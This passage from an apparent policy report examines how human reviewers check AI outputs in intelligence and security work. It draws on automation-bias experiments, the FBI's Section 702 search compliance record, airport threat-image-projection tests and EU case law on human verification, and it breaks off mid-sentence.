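Some screen designs try to make reviewers think before they accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, they followed wrong advice less than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that chose its screens based on analysts' preferences might choose one that does less to stop them accepting wrong output.

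Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may make experts more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

Whether that stubbornness is useful depends on how often the system is wrong. In the invented screening example, where 99 flags in 100 are false, an analyst who has already written "harmless, probably a wedding" is better able to resist a score of 94. The same habit could lead a linguist to defend their own mistakes against a translation model that is nearly always right.

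### Confidence scores

A confidence display is meant to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested one in a simulator with 30 instructor pilots, who used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability.

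Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

Knowing when to trust a model doesn't always lead to better decisions. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), people guessed strangers' incomes with a model's help. Confidence scores helped them see when to trust the model, but their accuracy didn't improve, apparently because they knew little that the model didn't. A linguist who sees "60% confident" beside a sentence in a dialect they can't read has a similar problem, because they have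 reason to doubt the model's output but can't correct it.

Confidence scores also can't reveal an error in the data. If a database records a school as a barracks, software may assign a high confidence score when it matches the building to that record.

### Explanations

Several large experiments have found that reviewers who can see a tool's reasoning do not catch more of its mistakes, though people often assume they will. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of tests with 3,800 people. In most of the tests, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

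Clinicians did no better in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), a study that gave 457 of them short descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Some of the AI models whose predictions they saw were systematically biased, and some came with images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy (baseline 73.0%) |
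|---|---:|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The clinicians most needed help when the AI was biased, but the explanation recovered only about two of the 11 points they had lost, and that difference could have been due to chance.

Explanations from language models can mislead people too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. Giving people arguments on both sides made this less common, but didn't clearly work better than giving them search results.

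Sources seem to help more than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 participants and found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model also supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Fok and Weld's paper *In Search of Verifiability* suggests a reason for these mixed results. It argues that an explanation helps a decision only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. In the maze studies, checking a marked route took less effort than solving the maze, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't make the diagnosis much easier to verify. An analyst can check a flag against the original sentence, the two messages before it and the date, while "flagged because of language associated with attack planning"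 only gives the analyst a reason to believe the tool.

Source links still don't show the reviewer what a summary omits. A screen could help a little by listing the documents the summary never cites, so that the reviewer can draw the sample from those. No published test shows how many omissions intelligence analysts would find this way.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two people who look at the same output will tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never speak to each other. Adding another person still appeals to agencies because it seems to double the protection. The NSA's deputy director, for example, promised a double and even a triple check.

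In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong outputs, 80 are obviously wrong and 20 are convincing. Each reviewer misses 5% of the obvious ones and 90% of the convincing ones, for a total of 22. If two reviewers' misses were unrelated, both would miss about five of the 100. In this example, both miss about 16, nearly all of them convincing. A third reviewer would lower that only to about 15. Reviewers tend to miss the same convincing errors because they all see the same misleading material, such as a plausible mistranslation or an outdated record.

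Reviewers who know about each other may also put in less effort. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that a second crew member did not reduce errors associated with automation bias.

Something similar happens when the first inspector is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Late in the task, those with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so recording the time spent on each board would not have revealed the difference.

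Combining judgements works better when they are made independently. The face examiners in Phillips and colleagues' study never saw the algorithms' answers. When the researchers averaged one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score, the result was more accurate than the average of two examiners' ratings. The software and the examiner evidently made different mistakes. Most agencies' tools show the analyst the software's answer first, which loses some of this advantage.

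To be useful, a second reviewer therefore needs to start without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion and, where possible, the tool's. They should also have different material, such as the audio recording if the first reviewer read a translation. At Minab, a second officer with only the same database entry would have signed off without knowing about the school, which a recent photograph might have shown.

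### Which remedies work at high volume

The hypothetical queue of 1,000 flags a day gives a rough idea of what each remedy costs. The times per flag are assumptions.

| Remedy | Reviewer time per flag | Reviewers needed for this step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source passage beside the output | None added; may save time | None |
| Confidence display | A few seconds | Less than one |
| Enforced pause | 30 seconds | About 1 |
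| Judging the original message first | 3 minutes | About 6 |
| Full check with an outside source | 30 minutes | 62.5 |
| Two independent full checks | 60 minutes | 125 |

An agency can show source passages and confidence scores at almost any workload, but the scores are worth showing only if it has confirmed that low scores go with more errors. A 30-second enforced pause is also feasible, but people dislike it, and some will spend it looking at another screen. Ten reviewers could judge first if the originals are short, but this would take more than half of their day, leaving time for a full check of only about 60 of the 1,000 flags.

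Automated comparison with an independent source also works at high volume, because people review only the conflicts. Some targeting experts hope to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies.

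Such a feature could prevent another Minab if its data comes from a different source than the original record. It could also make reviewers less careful, as the robot apparently did in the circuit-board experiment. An agency that adds one should test whether its reviewers still catch the errors the feature misses.

The other remedies require fewer flags or more staff. No screen design will let someone investigate a traveller's unexplained score in 4.8 minutes, or discover what a summary of 3,000 documents left out. A second independent reviewer is realistic only for a small share of cases, and it makes sense to choose those cases by how much harm a mistake would do. For example, the case for two full checks is stronger for a watchlist nomination than for a routine tip.

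At this scale, reviewers can't read every agent's log after the event. An agency could instead make the agent stop for a reviewer's decision before the few steps that matter most, such as searching for an American's name or sending a report, and show the reviewer only the evidence for that step. The reviewer would still miss an earlier search that the agent should have run but didn't. But with one five-minute decision per run, the ten reviewers could supervise 960 runs a day, compared with 120 if they read all 40 steps at a minute each.

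## How to hold personnel accountable in daily operation

Reviewers who have enough time and a good screen may still not check carefully. The official rules are based on the assumption that reviewers will check carefully if they know they must answer for the result. Experiments support this assumption only under certain conditions. The FBI's long effort to control its own searches provides the best record of what happens when an agency tries this approach.

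### Does accountability improve checking?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the idea directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. A computer aid announced events and recommended responses, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction.

People are poor at checking an automated aid when nobody holds them to account. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students in which the aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without one missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's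 accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the real figure was 94%.

In the 2000 experiment, the researchers told some students that they would later have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Those held accountable for their speed or their tracking did no better than students who had nothing to justify. The students evidently put their effort into what they expected to be asked about. An agency that asks analysts about their backlog every week but never about their accuracy is therefore holding them accountable for speed.

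Professionals may respond less to accountability than students do. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this may only mean that conscientious pilots do both. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) summarises a later study in which accountability made salespeople distort information somewhat less but had no such effect on auditors. Analysts probably resemble pilots and auditors more than students, so an agency shouldn't expect much from reminding analysts that they are responsible. Research is also scarce, as Wilkins points out in a thesis on accountability and automation.

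### Judging the decision or the result

Process accountability requires people to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability judges only the result. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed person whose opinion they don't know. They tend to say what that person wants to hear if they know what it is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

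Process accountability suits most intelligence work because outcomes are often unknown or a matter of luck. Suppose two analysts each confirm a flag without reading the original message, and only one of the suspects turns out to be a real attacker. Judging the analysts by results would credit one and fault the other, even though both skipped the same check.

Judging people by outcomes works better where they learn the outcomes quickly. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues followed more than a thousand forecasters for ten months. Those held accountable for their results became more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, although the second group was better at sharing knowledge. An agency could reasonably judge linguists partly by how often a second linguist finds their translations wrong, but it can't judge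 an analyst that way on a flag that nobody will ever confirm or rule out.

Having to justify a decision also has risks. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, describes how it can lead people to favour their own group's usual way of deciding. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that guessing what a third party would prefer can make decisions worse. An analyst whose supervisor is known to like the AI tool will find it easier to justify agreeing with it.

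Penalties also affect which mistakes people make. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is real, *M* the penalty an analyst expects for clearing a real attacker, and *F* the penalty for confirming an innocent person. An analyst who wants only to protect their career will confirm the flag whenever

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If the penalties for missing an attacker and for confirming a false flag are equal, the analyst confirms flags that are more likely than not to be real. If the penalty for missing an attacker is 1,000 times as large, the analyst confirms any flag with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. The average flag in the hypothetical screening has a 1% chance, so this analyst would confirm nearly all of them defensively.

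After a scandal over a wrongful arrest, analysts may instead feel pressure to reject flags. If the penalty for confirming a flag on an innocent person is 100 times the penalty for missing an attacker, analysts will reject any flag they are less than 99% sure of, and lose real leads. Whoever sets the penalties therefore also sets how sure analysts must be before they confirm a flag, perhaps without realising it.

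### The FBI's searches for Americans

The best-documented attempt to hold intelligence personnel accountable for routine decisions concerns Section 702. The FBI receives some of the communications collected under that law, covering about 3% of Section 702 targets in 2025. Its staff can choose to run ordinary database searches of these communications for an American's name or phone number.

Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to do so, and be reasonably likely to succeed based on specific facts. Reviewers found no significant problems in the first several years. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found growing numbers of improper searches and attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).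 The batch job function made this worse because it ran many searches at once, so one bad choice could produce thousands of violations.

In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them, violated the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. In one case, the bureau had gone against its lawyers' advice and searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems. In another, a contract linguist had searched for colleagues and relatives.

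The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring a written reason for each search for an American, along with new guidance and training. It set up an internal audit office the following year. Serious violations continued. In a 2022 opinion, the court described searches for 133 people whom police had arrested around the protests of mid-2020, and a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the batch search said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but only eight of the identifiers searched had enough of a foreign connection to justify it.

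Staff also ran more than 20,000 searches on people affiliated with groups suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Senior officials blamed "confusion among the workforce". The bureau's lawyers and the Justice Department, who enforced the standard, often disagreed over basic definitions, and poor communication between them delayed reports of violations to the court, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022).

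The FBI made more changes in 2021 and 2022. General searches of its databases had included Section 702 data by default, so staff could search it without meaning to. The new rules required them to opt in. Lawyers had to approve large batches of searches, and specified officials had to approve sensitive ones, such as those about politicians or journalists. In 2023 the FBI added escalating penalties for carelessness. After a first improper search, employees lost access until they had retrained and received individual counselling from a lawyer. Repeated improper searches could lead to reassignment. The bureau referred reckless or deliberate misuse to its Inspection Division.

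| Year to 30 November | Searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---:|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | Opt-in; approval for large batches |
| 2022 | about 204,000 (119,383 without duplicates) | Approval for sensitive searches; more training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval for every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable change |

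The first two totals in the table come from the encyclopedia article, which cites an official transparency report. The FBI figure of 119,383 comes from *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the last three years come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). ODNI says the number "increased slightly" in 2025, but it rose by about a third.

### What the 2024 law required

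The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 put many of the FBI's own rules into statute and added others. FBI staff with access to the raw data must complete training every year. Before searching for an American, they must write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. They may not search solely for evidence of a crime, except in an emergency or to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence. Political appointees may not take part in approving certain sensitive searches or batch jobs.

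The law also requires escalating penalties for unintentional violations and "zero tolerance" for wilful ones. Supervisors face consequences for improper searches by their staff, and the FBI must hold its senior leaders accountable for compliance. Justice Department lawyers must audit every search for an American within 180 days. The FBI's own auditors also review every one, so three people or offices examine each search, one beforehand and two afterwards.

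Compliance seems to have improved. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report that the board did not vote on, put the share of proper searches at 98.5% for April to November 2024. A government fact sheet, ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9%. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

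### What caused the fall

Nobody can attribute these improvements to a single rule, because the changes overlapped. The largest fall in searches, between 2021 and 2022, came before the penalties and the 2024 law. About 1.9 million of the searches in 2021 came from batch jobs about potential victims of foreign hackers, so part of the fall was the end of an unusual case. Excluding those searches, the total still fell by about 86%. The opt-in rule must explain some of that because it prevents accidental searches, but it doesn't make people more careful about the searches they intend to run.

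The next big drop, of about 90% between 2023 and 2024, followed the new penalties and coincided with the approval rule and the ban on most crime-only searches. Any of these could have caused much of the drop. But the years after 2019 suggest that written reasons and training weren't enough by themselves. The inspector general had only a year of data under the new law, and so was cautious about how long the improvement would last.

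Some of the fall may have been harmful. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they were very concerned that staff were not running searches they should. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff listed paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of professional reprisals among the possible reasons. The penalty formula predicts this defensive behaviour, because an improper search brings a suspension but nobody audits the searches an agent decides not to make. The 98.5% therefore covers only improper searches, not missed ones. No official report estimates how many useful searches staff have avoided.

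The counts may also be incomplete. In March 2026, the surveillance court objected to filter tools that agencies had built to sort the messages, according to The American Prospect, citing a New York Times report. The court's opinion is still classified. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on Section 702, argues from press accounts that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA have used such tools to find Americans' messages without counting this as a search. If so, the agencies may have shifted some of their searching to tools that the rules didn't cover.

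*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Section 702 has lapsed, but collection under it can continue until 17 March 2027. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates object to renewing it without major reforms, such as requiring a warrant to search for Americans. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. The court-approved procedures contain many of the 2024 rules for FBI staff, so those rules presumably last at least as long as the collection.

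### What carries over to AI

An auditor can judge an FBI search from the written record, because the question is whether the searcher had good enough reasons at the time. Process accountability for AI output can work the same way. An auditor can find out whether the analyst opened the original message before agreeing that the student in Ohio was planning an attack, even if no one ever knows for certain whether the student was.

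Reviewing 7,413 searches a year, however, means only about 20 a day, while the hypothetical office with ten reviewers receives 1,000 flags a day. Examining each flag three times would mean 3,000 examinations a day for one tool, so an agency would have to reserve that treatment for the most serious decisions. Even at the FBI's smaller scale, the internal audit office has long had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau moved to eliminate the office's director position and fold the office into another division.

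The filter tools show why the rules need careful wording. If approval is required only when somebody types an American's name, a search by meaning does not need it. A rule for AI should apply whenever a result identifies an American and the operator wants to open it or act on it, however the result was found.

### Deliberate misuse

Most of the FBI's violations involved people who misunderstood a rule or were careless with it. A smaller problem is staff who knowingly break rules for private reasons. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, described 12 such cases since the start of 2003.

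One employee overseas listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years. He was discovered after a woman he was in a sexual relationship with suspected it and told another government employee. Another employee thought her husband was unfaithful and targeted a foreign number she had found in his phone, and the system collected his calls. In a third case, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. He said he wanted to practise. An audit caught him within four days, and he was demoted and lost half his pay for two months.

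Routine audits found only some of these cases. Others emerged when employees confessed, sometimes around the time of lie-detector tests for their security clearances. One man admitted in 2011 to a search he made in 2004. Several employees resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them. The inspector general referred some cases to the Justice Department, but none led to a prosecution.

Twelve cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the count includes only known cases. If many of these people came forward themselves, there were probably others who didn't. More training would have done little good, since they knew they had no work reason to look. They needed to expect that somebody would notice quickly, and the four-day audit is the letter's best example of quick detection.

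AI could make this kind of misuse harder to spot. An employee who typed an ex-partner's address left an obvious trace, but one who asks an agent to "summarise contacts between these three towns" might get the same messages from an innocent-looking request. The agency needs a record of what the employee asked, which messages the agent returned, and which ones the employee opened.

### A design for daily use

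An accountability system for AI output can be fairly simple. Its parts are familiar from the FBI case and other fields, though no agency is known to have tested them together.

Every output that leaves the review queue should carry the name of the one person who accepted it, at least in the agency's internal records. A supervisor who approves the report should answer separately for that approval. So that an inquiry can look beyond the reviewer and supervisor, the agency should also record who chose the tool, who set the score that triggers a flag, who accepted the latest version, and who decided how many flags a reviewer must handle.

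**A log should record what the reviewer saw and did.** It should keep the output exactly as it appeared on the screen, with its score, the model version and the data source, because the same tool may give a different answer next month. It should also show which documents the reviewer opened, what they decided and whether a supervisor changed the decision. Directive 505 requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, but an audit of the software need not include any of this.

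An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes a procedure for strikes that use AI recommendations. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. If the model had changed recently or the data came from a partner, a flag would require fuller records and a review afterwards. Nobody has shown that reciting a score makes a commander think harder about it, but the procedure would give investigators a much better record.

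**Reviewers should give a reason for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one.** Many systems would require a reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the machine, which makes agreeing easier. FBI staff apparently ran fewer searches partly because each one meant paperwork, and reviewers would probably reject fewer outputs for the same reason. One sentence is enough, as long as it refers to evidence. "Original message names the hall and the date" is a reason, while "high score" only repeats the tool's output. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 1,000 flags a day would take a little over eight hours, or roughly one extra reviewer.

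**Labels on reports.** ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 that includes instructions for citing AI-generated material and AI services, Federal News Network reported. The standard applies to open-source and commercial information. Intercepted messages should be covered too, and each label should list what the software contributed and what a person verified. A label could read, "Software selected and translated this message. An analyst read the original. There is no second source." A label with only the words "AI-assisted" would soon appear on nearly every report and give readers very little information.

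**Protected reporting.** The outside office that takes reports of misuse should also take reports of faulty tools and impossible workloads. Staff also need a safe way to report their own mistakes. American aviation has had a similar scheme, run by NASA, since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty, and the regulator learns about hazards it would otherwise miss. An intelligence agency could do the same for an analyst who approves a bad flag and later realises it. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate misuse or prevent the agency from correcting the mistake.

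The severity of consequences should depend much more on what the person did with the time and information they had than on how badly things turned out.

| What happened | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The reviewer followed the steps, but the evidence was misleading | Correct the report and fix the cause; no penalty |
| Carelessness | The reviewer skipped a step they had time for | Suspend access until retrained; stronger measures for repeats |
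| Abuse | The reviewer used the tool for a private purpose or falsified a reason | Remove access at once; dismissal and referral to prosecutors where justified |

To tell an honest error from carelessness, investigators can borrow a test from accident research and ask whether other competent people would have done the same thing in the same position. If most would have, punishing one of them won't prevent the next mistake. An analyst who rejects a real lead without reading it has been just as careless as one who accepts a false one, so penalties should apply to both.

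### One incident from flag to finding

Suppose the careful analyst from the training exercise did not handle the case of the student in Ohio. A supplier has just updated the agency's translation model, and the new version translates the dialect word for "generator" as "device". The tool flags the message about the hall. An analyst accepts the flag, a supervisor signs the report, and the FBI opens an assessment. When the student flies home from a family visit, border officers question them for five hours. A linguist rereads the message two weeks later and finds the mistake.

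The agency should first limit the damage, without waiting to decide who is to blame. It recalls the report and tells the FBI and the border officers why. Because the log records the model's version, the agency can also find every other flag that depended on the update and have linguists reread those messages.

Investigators then turn to the **operator**, an analyst who had 240 flags to handle in an eight-hour shift, or two minutes each, and spent 90 seconds on this one. The analyst read the translated summary but did not open the original thread, which takes about three minutes to read. The recorded reason was "summary describes a device and a crowd". The investigators give the same entry, mixed in with others, to ten trained analysts with a two-minute limit, and seven accept it. Ten others get five minutes per entry, and two accept it. The test is small, but it suggests the time limit mattered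 more than this analyst's carelessness. The analyst under review gets feedback and practice on mistranslations, and no penalty.

The **supervisor**, by contrast, was careless, because they had time to check the reports and didn't use it. The office allows supervisors ten minutes for each report, but this one approved 30 in 20 minutes without opening any of the originals. They lose the power to approve reports until they have retrained, and a second case within two years would count more heavily.

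The **approving official** had the most control. In January this official raised the daily load from 96 flags to 240, which cut the time for each from five minutes to two. Two supervisors warned in writing that analysts would stop reading the originals. The official also accepted the supplier's update without testing it on the agency's own messages. The official therefore bears most of the responsibility and should face formal discipline, with no further authority over tools or workloads until somebody more senior has reviewed the official's other decisions. Without the log and the written warnings, the analyst would probably have been blamed for a failure that was mostly the official's.

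The **supplier** had seen accuracy on this dialect fall in its own tests, but its release notes mentioned only improvements. An agency can't retrain or suspend a company, so its remedies have to be in the contract. This contract requires the supplier to disclose any known loss of accuracy, so the supplier must pay for rereading the affected messages. It also can't release another update until the agency has tested it. If the contract had not covered this, the agency would have had little recourse, and the official who signed it would have had to explain the omission.

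Small changes in the facts would change these findings. If the analyst had written "read original thread" but the log showed that they never opened it, the heavy workload would not excuse the false record. If the supervisors had never warned anyone about the quota, the official would seem less reckless but would still be responsible for setting a pace without finding out whether people could work at that pace. If the analyst had known the student and held a grudge, investigators would have to treat the case as possible abuse and examine everything else the analyst had opened.

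## How anyone can tell whether the checks are real

Investigators in the Ohio case could reconstruct one failed check from the log. An agency also needs to know how well its reviewers are doing before anything goes wrong. The override rate is the easiest number to produce, but an agency can learn very little from it alone.

Suppose reviewers reject 1% of a tool's outputs and never reject a right one. Out of 10,000 outputs, they reject 100.

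| How often the tool is wrong | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The reviewers in the first row catch every error and those in the last miss nine in ten, but a manager who tracks only the override rate would see 1% for both. The rate is even less informative if reviewers sometimes reject correct outputs. All 100 rejections in the first row could be of correct outputs, in which case the reviewers would have caught no errors.

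Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 1% after a new model arrives, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The tool's error rate would help separate these explanations, but the vendor's figure comes from its own test data. Measuring the error rate in the real queue requires someone to work out the right answers without relying on the reviewers.

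### Better measures

In a seeded error test, the agency places outputs it knows are wrong in a reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer catches. It should also plant outputs it knows are right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test's main weakness is that it covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

Blind re-review can find errors that the first review missed. A second reviewer takes a random sample of finished cases and decides them from the original material, without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include both accepted and rejected outputs. For example, if reviewers accepted 950 translations and rejected 50, second reviewers might re-examine 200 of the accepted translations and all 50 of the rejected ones.

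| First decision | Re-examined | Found to be wrong translations | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 200 of 950 | 16 | 76 |
| Rejected | 50 of 50 | 30 | 30 |

The tool was therefore wrong about 106 times in 1,000, and the first reviewers caught 30 of those errors, or 28%. Because the sample is small, the true share caught could be from about a fifth to two fifths. The estimate also depends on the second reviewers being right. At half an hour each, the 250 re-reviews would take 125 hours, so an agency might do this once or twice a year for each important tool.

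The same exercise shows that 30 of the 50 rejections, or 60%, were right. A low share suggests that reviewers are throwing away good outputs. But a high share doesn't prove they are careful, since a reviewer who rejected one obvious error a month and accepted everything else would score 100%.

Time per item is the easiest measure to collect, because most systems already log it. It can show that a check did not happen, as when an analyst spends 90 seconds on a thread that takes three minutes to read, but spending enough time on an item doesn't prove that the analyst checked it. In the circuit-board experiment, people who thought a robot had already inspected the boards looked for about as long but missed more defects.

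None of these measures shows whether the agency would do better without the tool. To find out, the agency could record the tool's recommendations on some analysts' cases without showing them to the analysts. Wang and Baiocchi advise randomly assigning people, rather than cases, in such a trial. An analyst who used the tool yesterday may decide differently today even when its output is hidden, so the cases without it aren't a fair comparison. In their design, some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. This requires a large group of analysts doing similar work, so it wouldn't suit an office of ten.

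### Threat image projection

Airports have long run seeded error tests on their X-ray screeners. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never find out whether they could spot one. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the false item; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

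Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The tests were taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers first asked how many tests it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. A score based on few images depends heavily on luck, because some images are much harder than others. With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, which is good enough for comparing groups. For decisions about one person's job, they cite a recommended minimum of 80%, and ideally more than 90%. Reaching 90% took an average of 481 images per screener in half a year, and in the last half-year of the data no screener had seen enough.

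They also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item 79% of the time. The odds of finding it were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose score on the projected images was one standard deviation above average. But scores on the projected images were higher overall, so an airport shouldn't expect a screener who catches 90% of them to catch 90% of real weapons.

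Seeded tests can reveal bad working conditions as well as weak reviewers. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study using data from such tests in which detection started to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

One limit of the method is that some false items look fake, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six looked artificial. The effect was small. They estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the items instead of 11.7% if none had been badly aligned with the rest of the bag. Familiarity with the images may matter more. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners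 had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the pictures.

The airport's system also kept no usable record of false alarms, so it couldn't be used to identify a screener who scored well by stopping too many bags. A screener who presses the button and learns that no test item is present may also wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the covert tests, which also cover hand searches.

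### Seeding an intelligence queue

At that airport's rate of 2.9%, the hypothetical office with ten reviewers and 1,000 flags a day would plant 29 test flags a day, about three per reviewer. Reviewing them would take the staff a little over two hours in total each day. Each reviewer would see 100 test flags in about seven weeks and 481 in about eight months. The airport's figures may not apply to flags, but they suggest that an agency could judge an office fairly soon but would need much longer to judge an individual reviewer. If the agency replaces the model every month, an eight-month score will mix results from eight models.

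The type of test case an agency should plant depends on the queue. In the invented screening of 10 million people, 99 flags in 100 are false, so reviewers already see plenty of wrong outputs. They rarely see a real target, so the agency should plant some. In a translation queue, it should plant mistranslations. To test for omissions, the agency would have to place an important message among those the tool ranked low, which makes sense only if someone is assigned to check them.

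Realistic seeds would be harder to make than pictures of bombs. An analyst who looks up an invented suspect and finds no phone, no visa and no relatives will soon guess it's a test. Old cases with the names and details changed would probably work better. If a reviewer accepts a test flag, the agency also has to stop it before it reaches the FBI or a watchlist, which means marking it in a part of the system the reviewer can't see. The agency should occasionally let one go as far as the supervisor, to covertly test the next check.

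No intelligence agency is known to have published results from a test like this, though some may run them in secret.

### What European law requires

Courts have had to decide what makes a human check real enough to protect people's rights. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an EU directive under which airlines send booking records to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares travellers with police databases and preset criteria. According to European Commission figures cited by the Court, at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out, after individual review, to be wrong matches.

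The Court let the directive stand but interpreted it strictly. Given so many false matches, it reasoned, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human verification that follows. It required the following of that verification:

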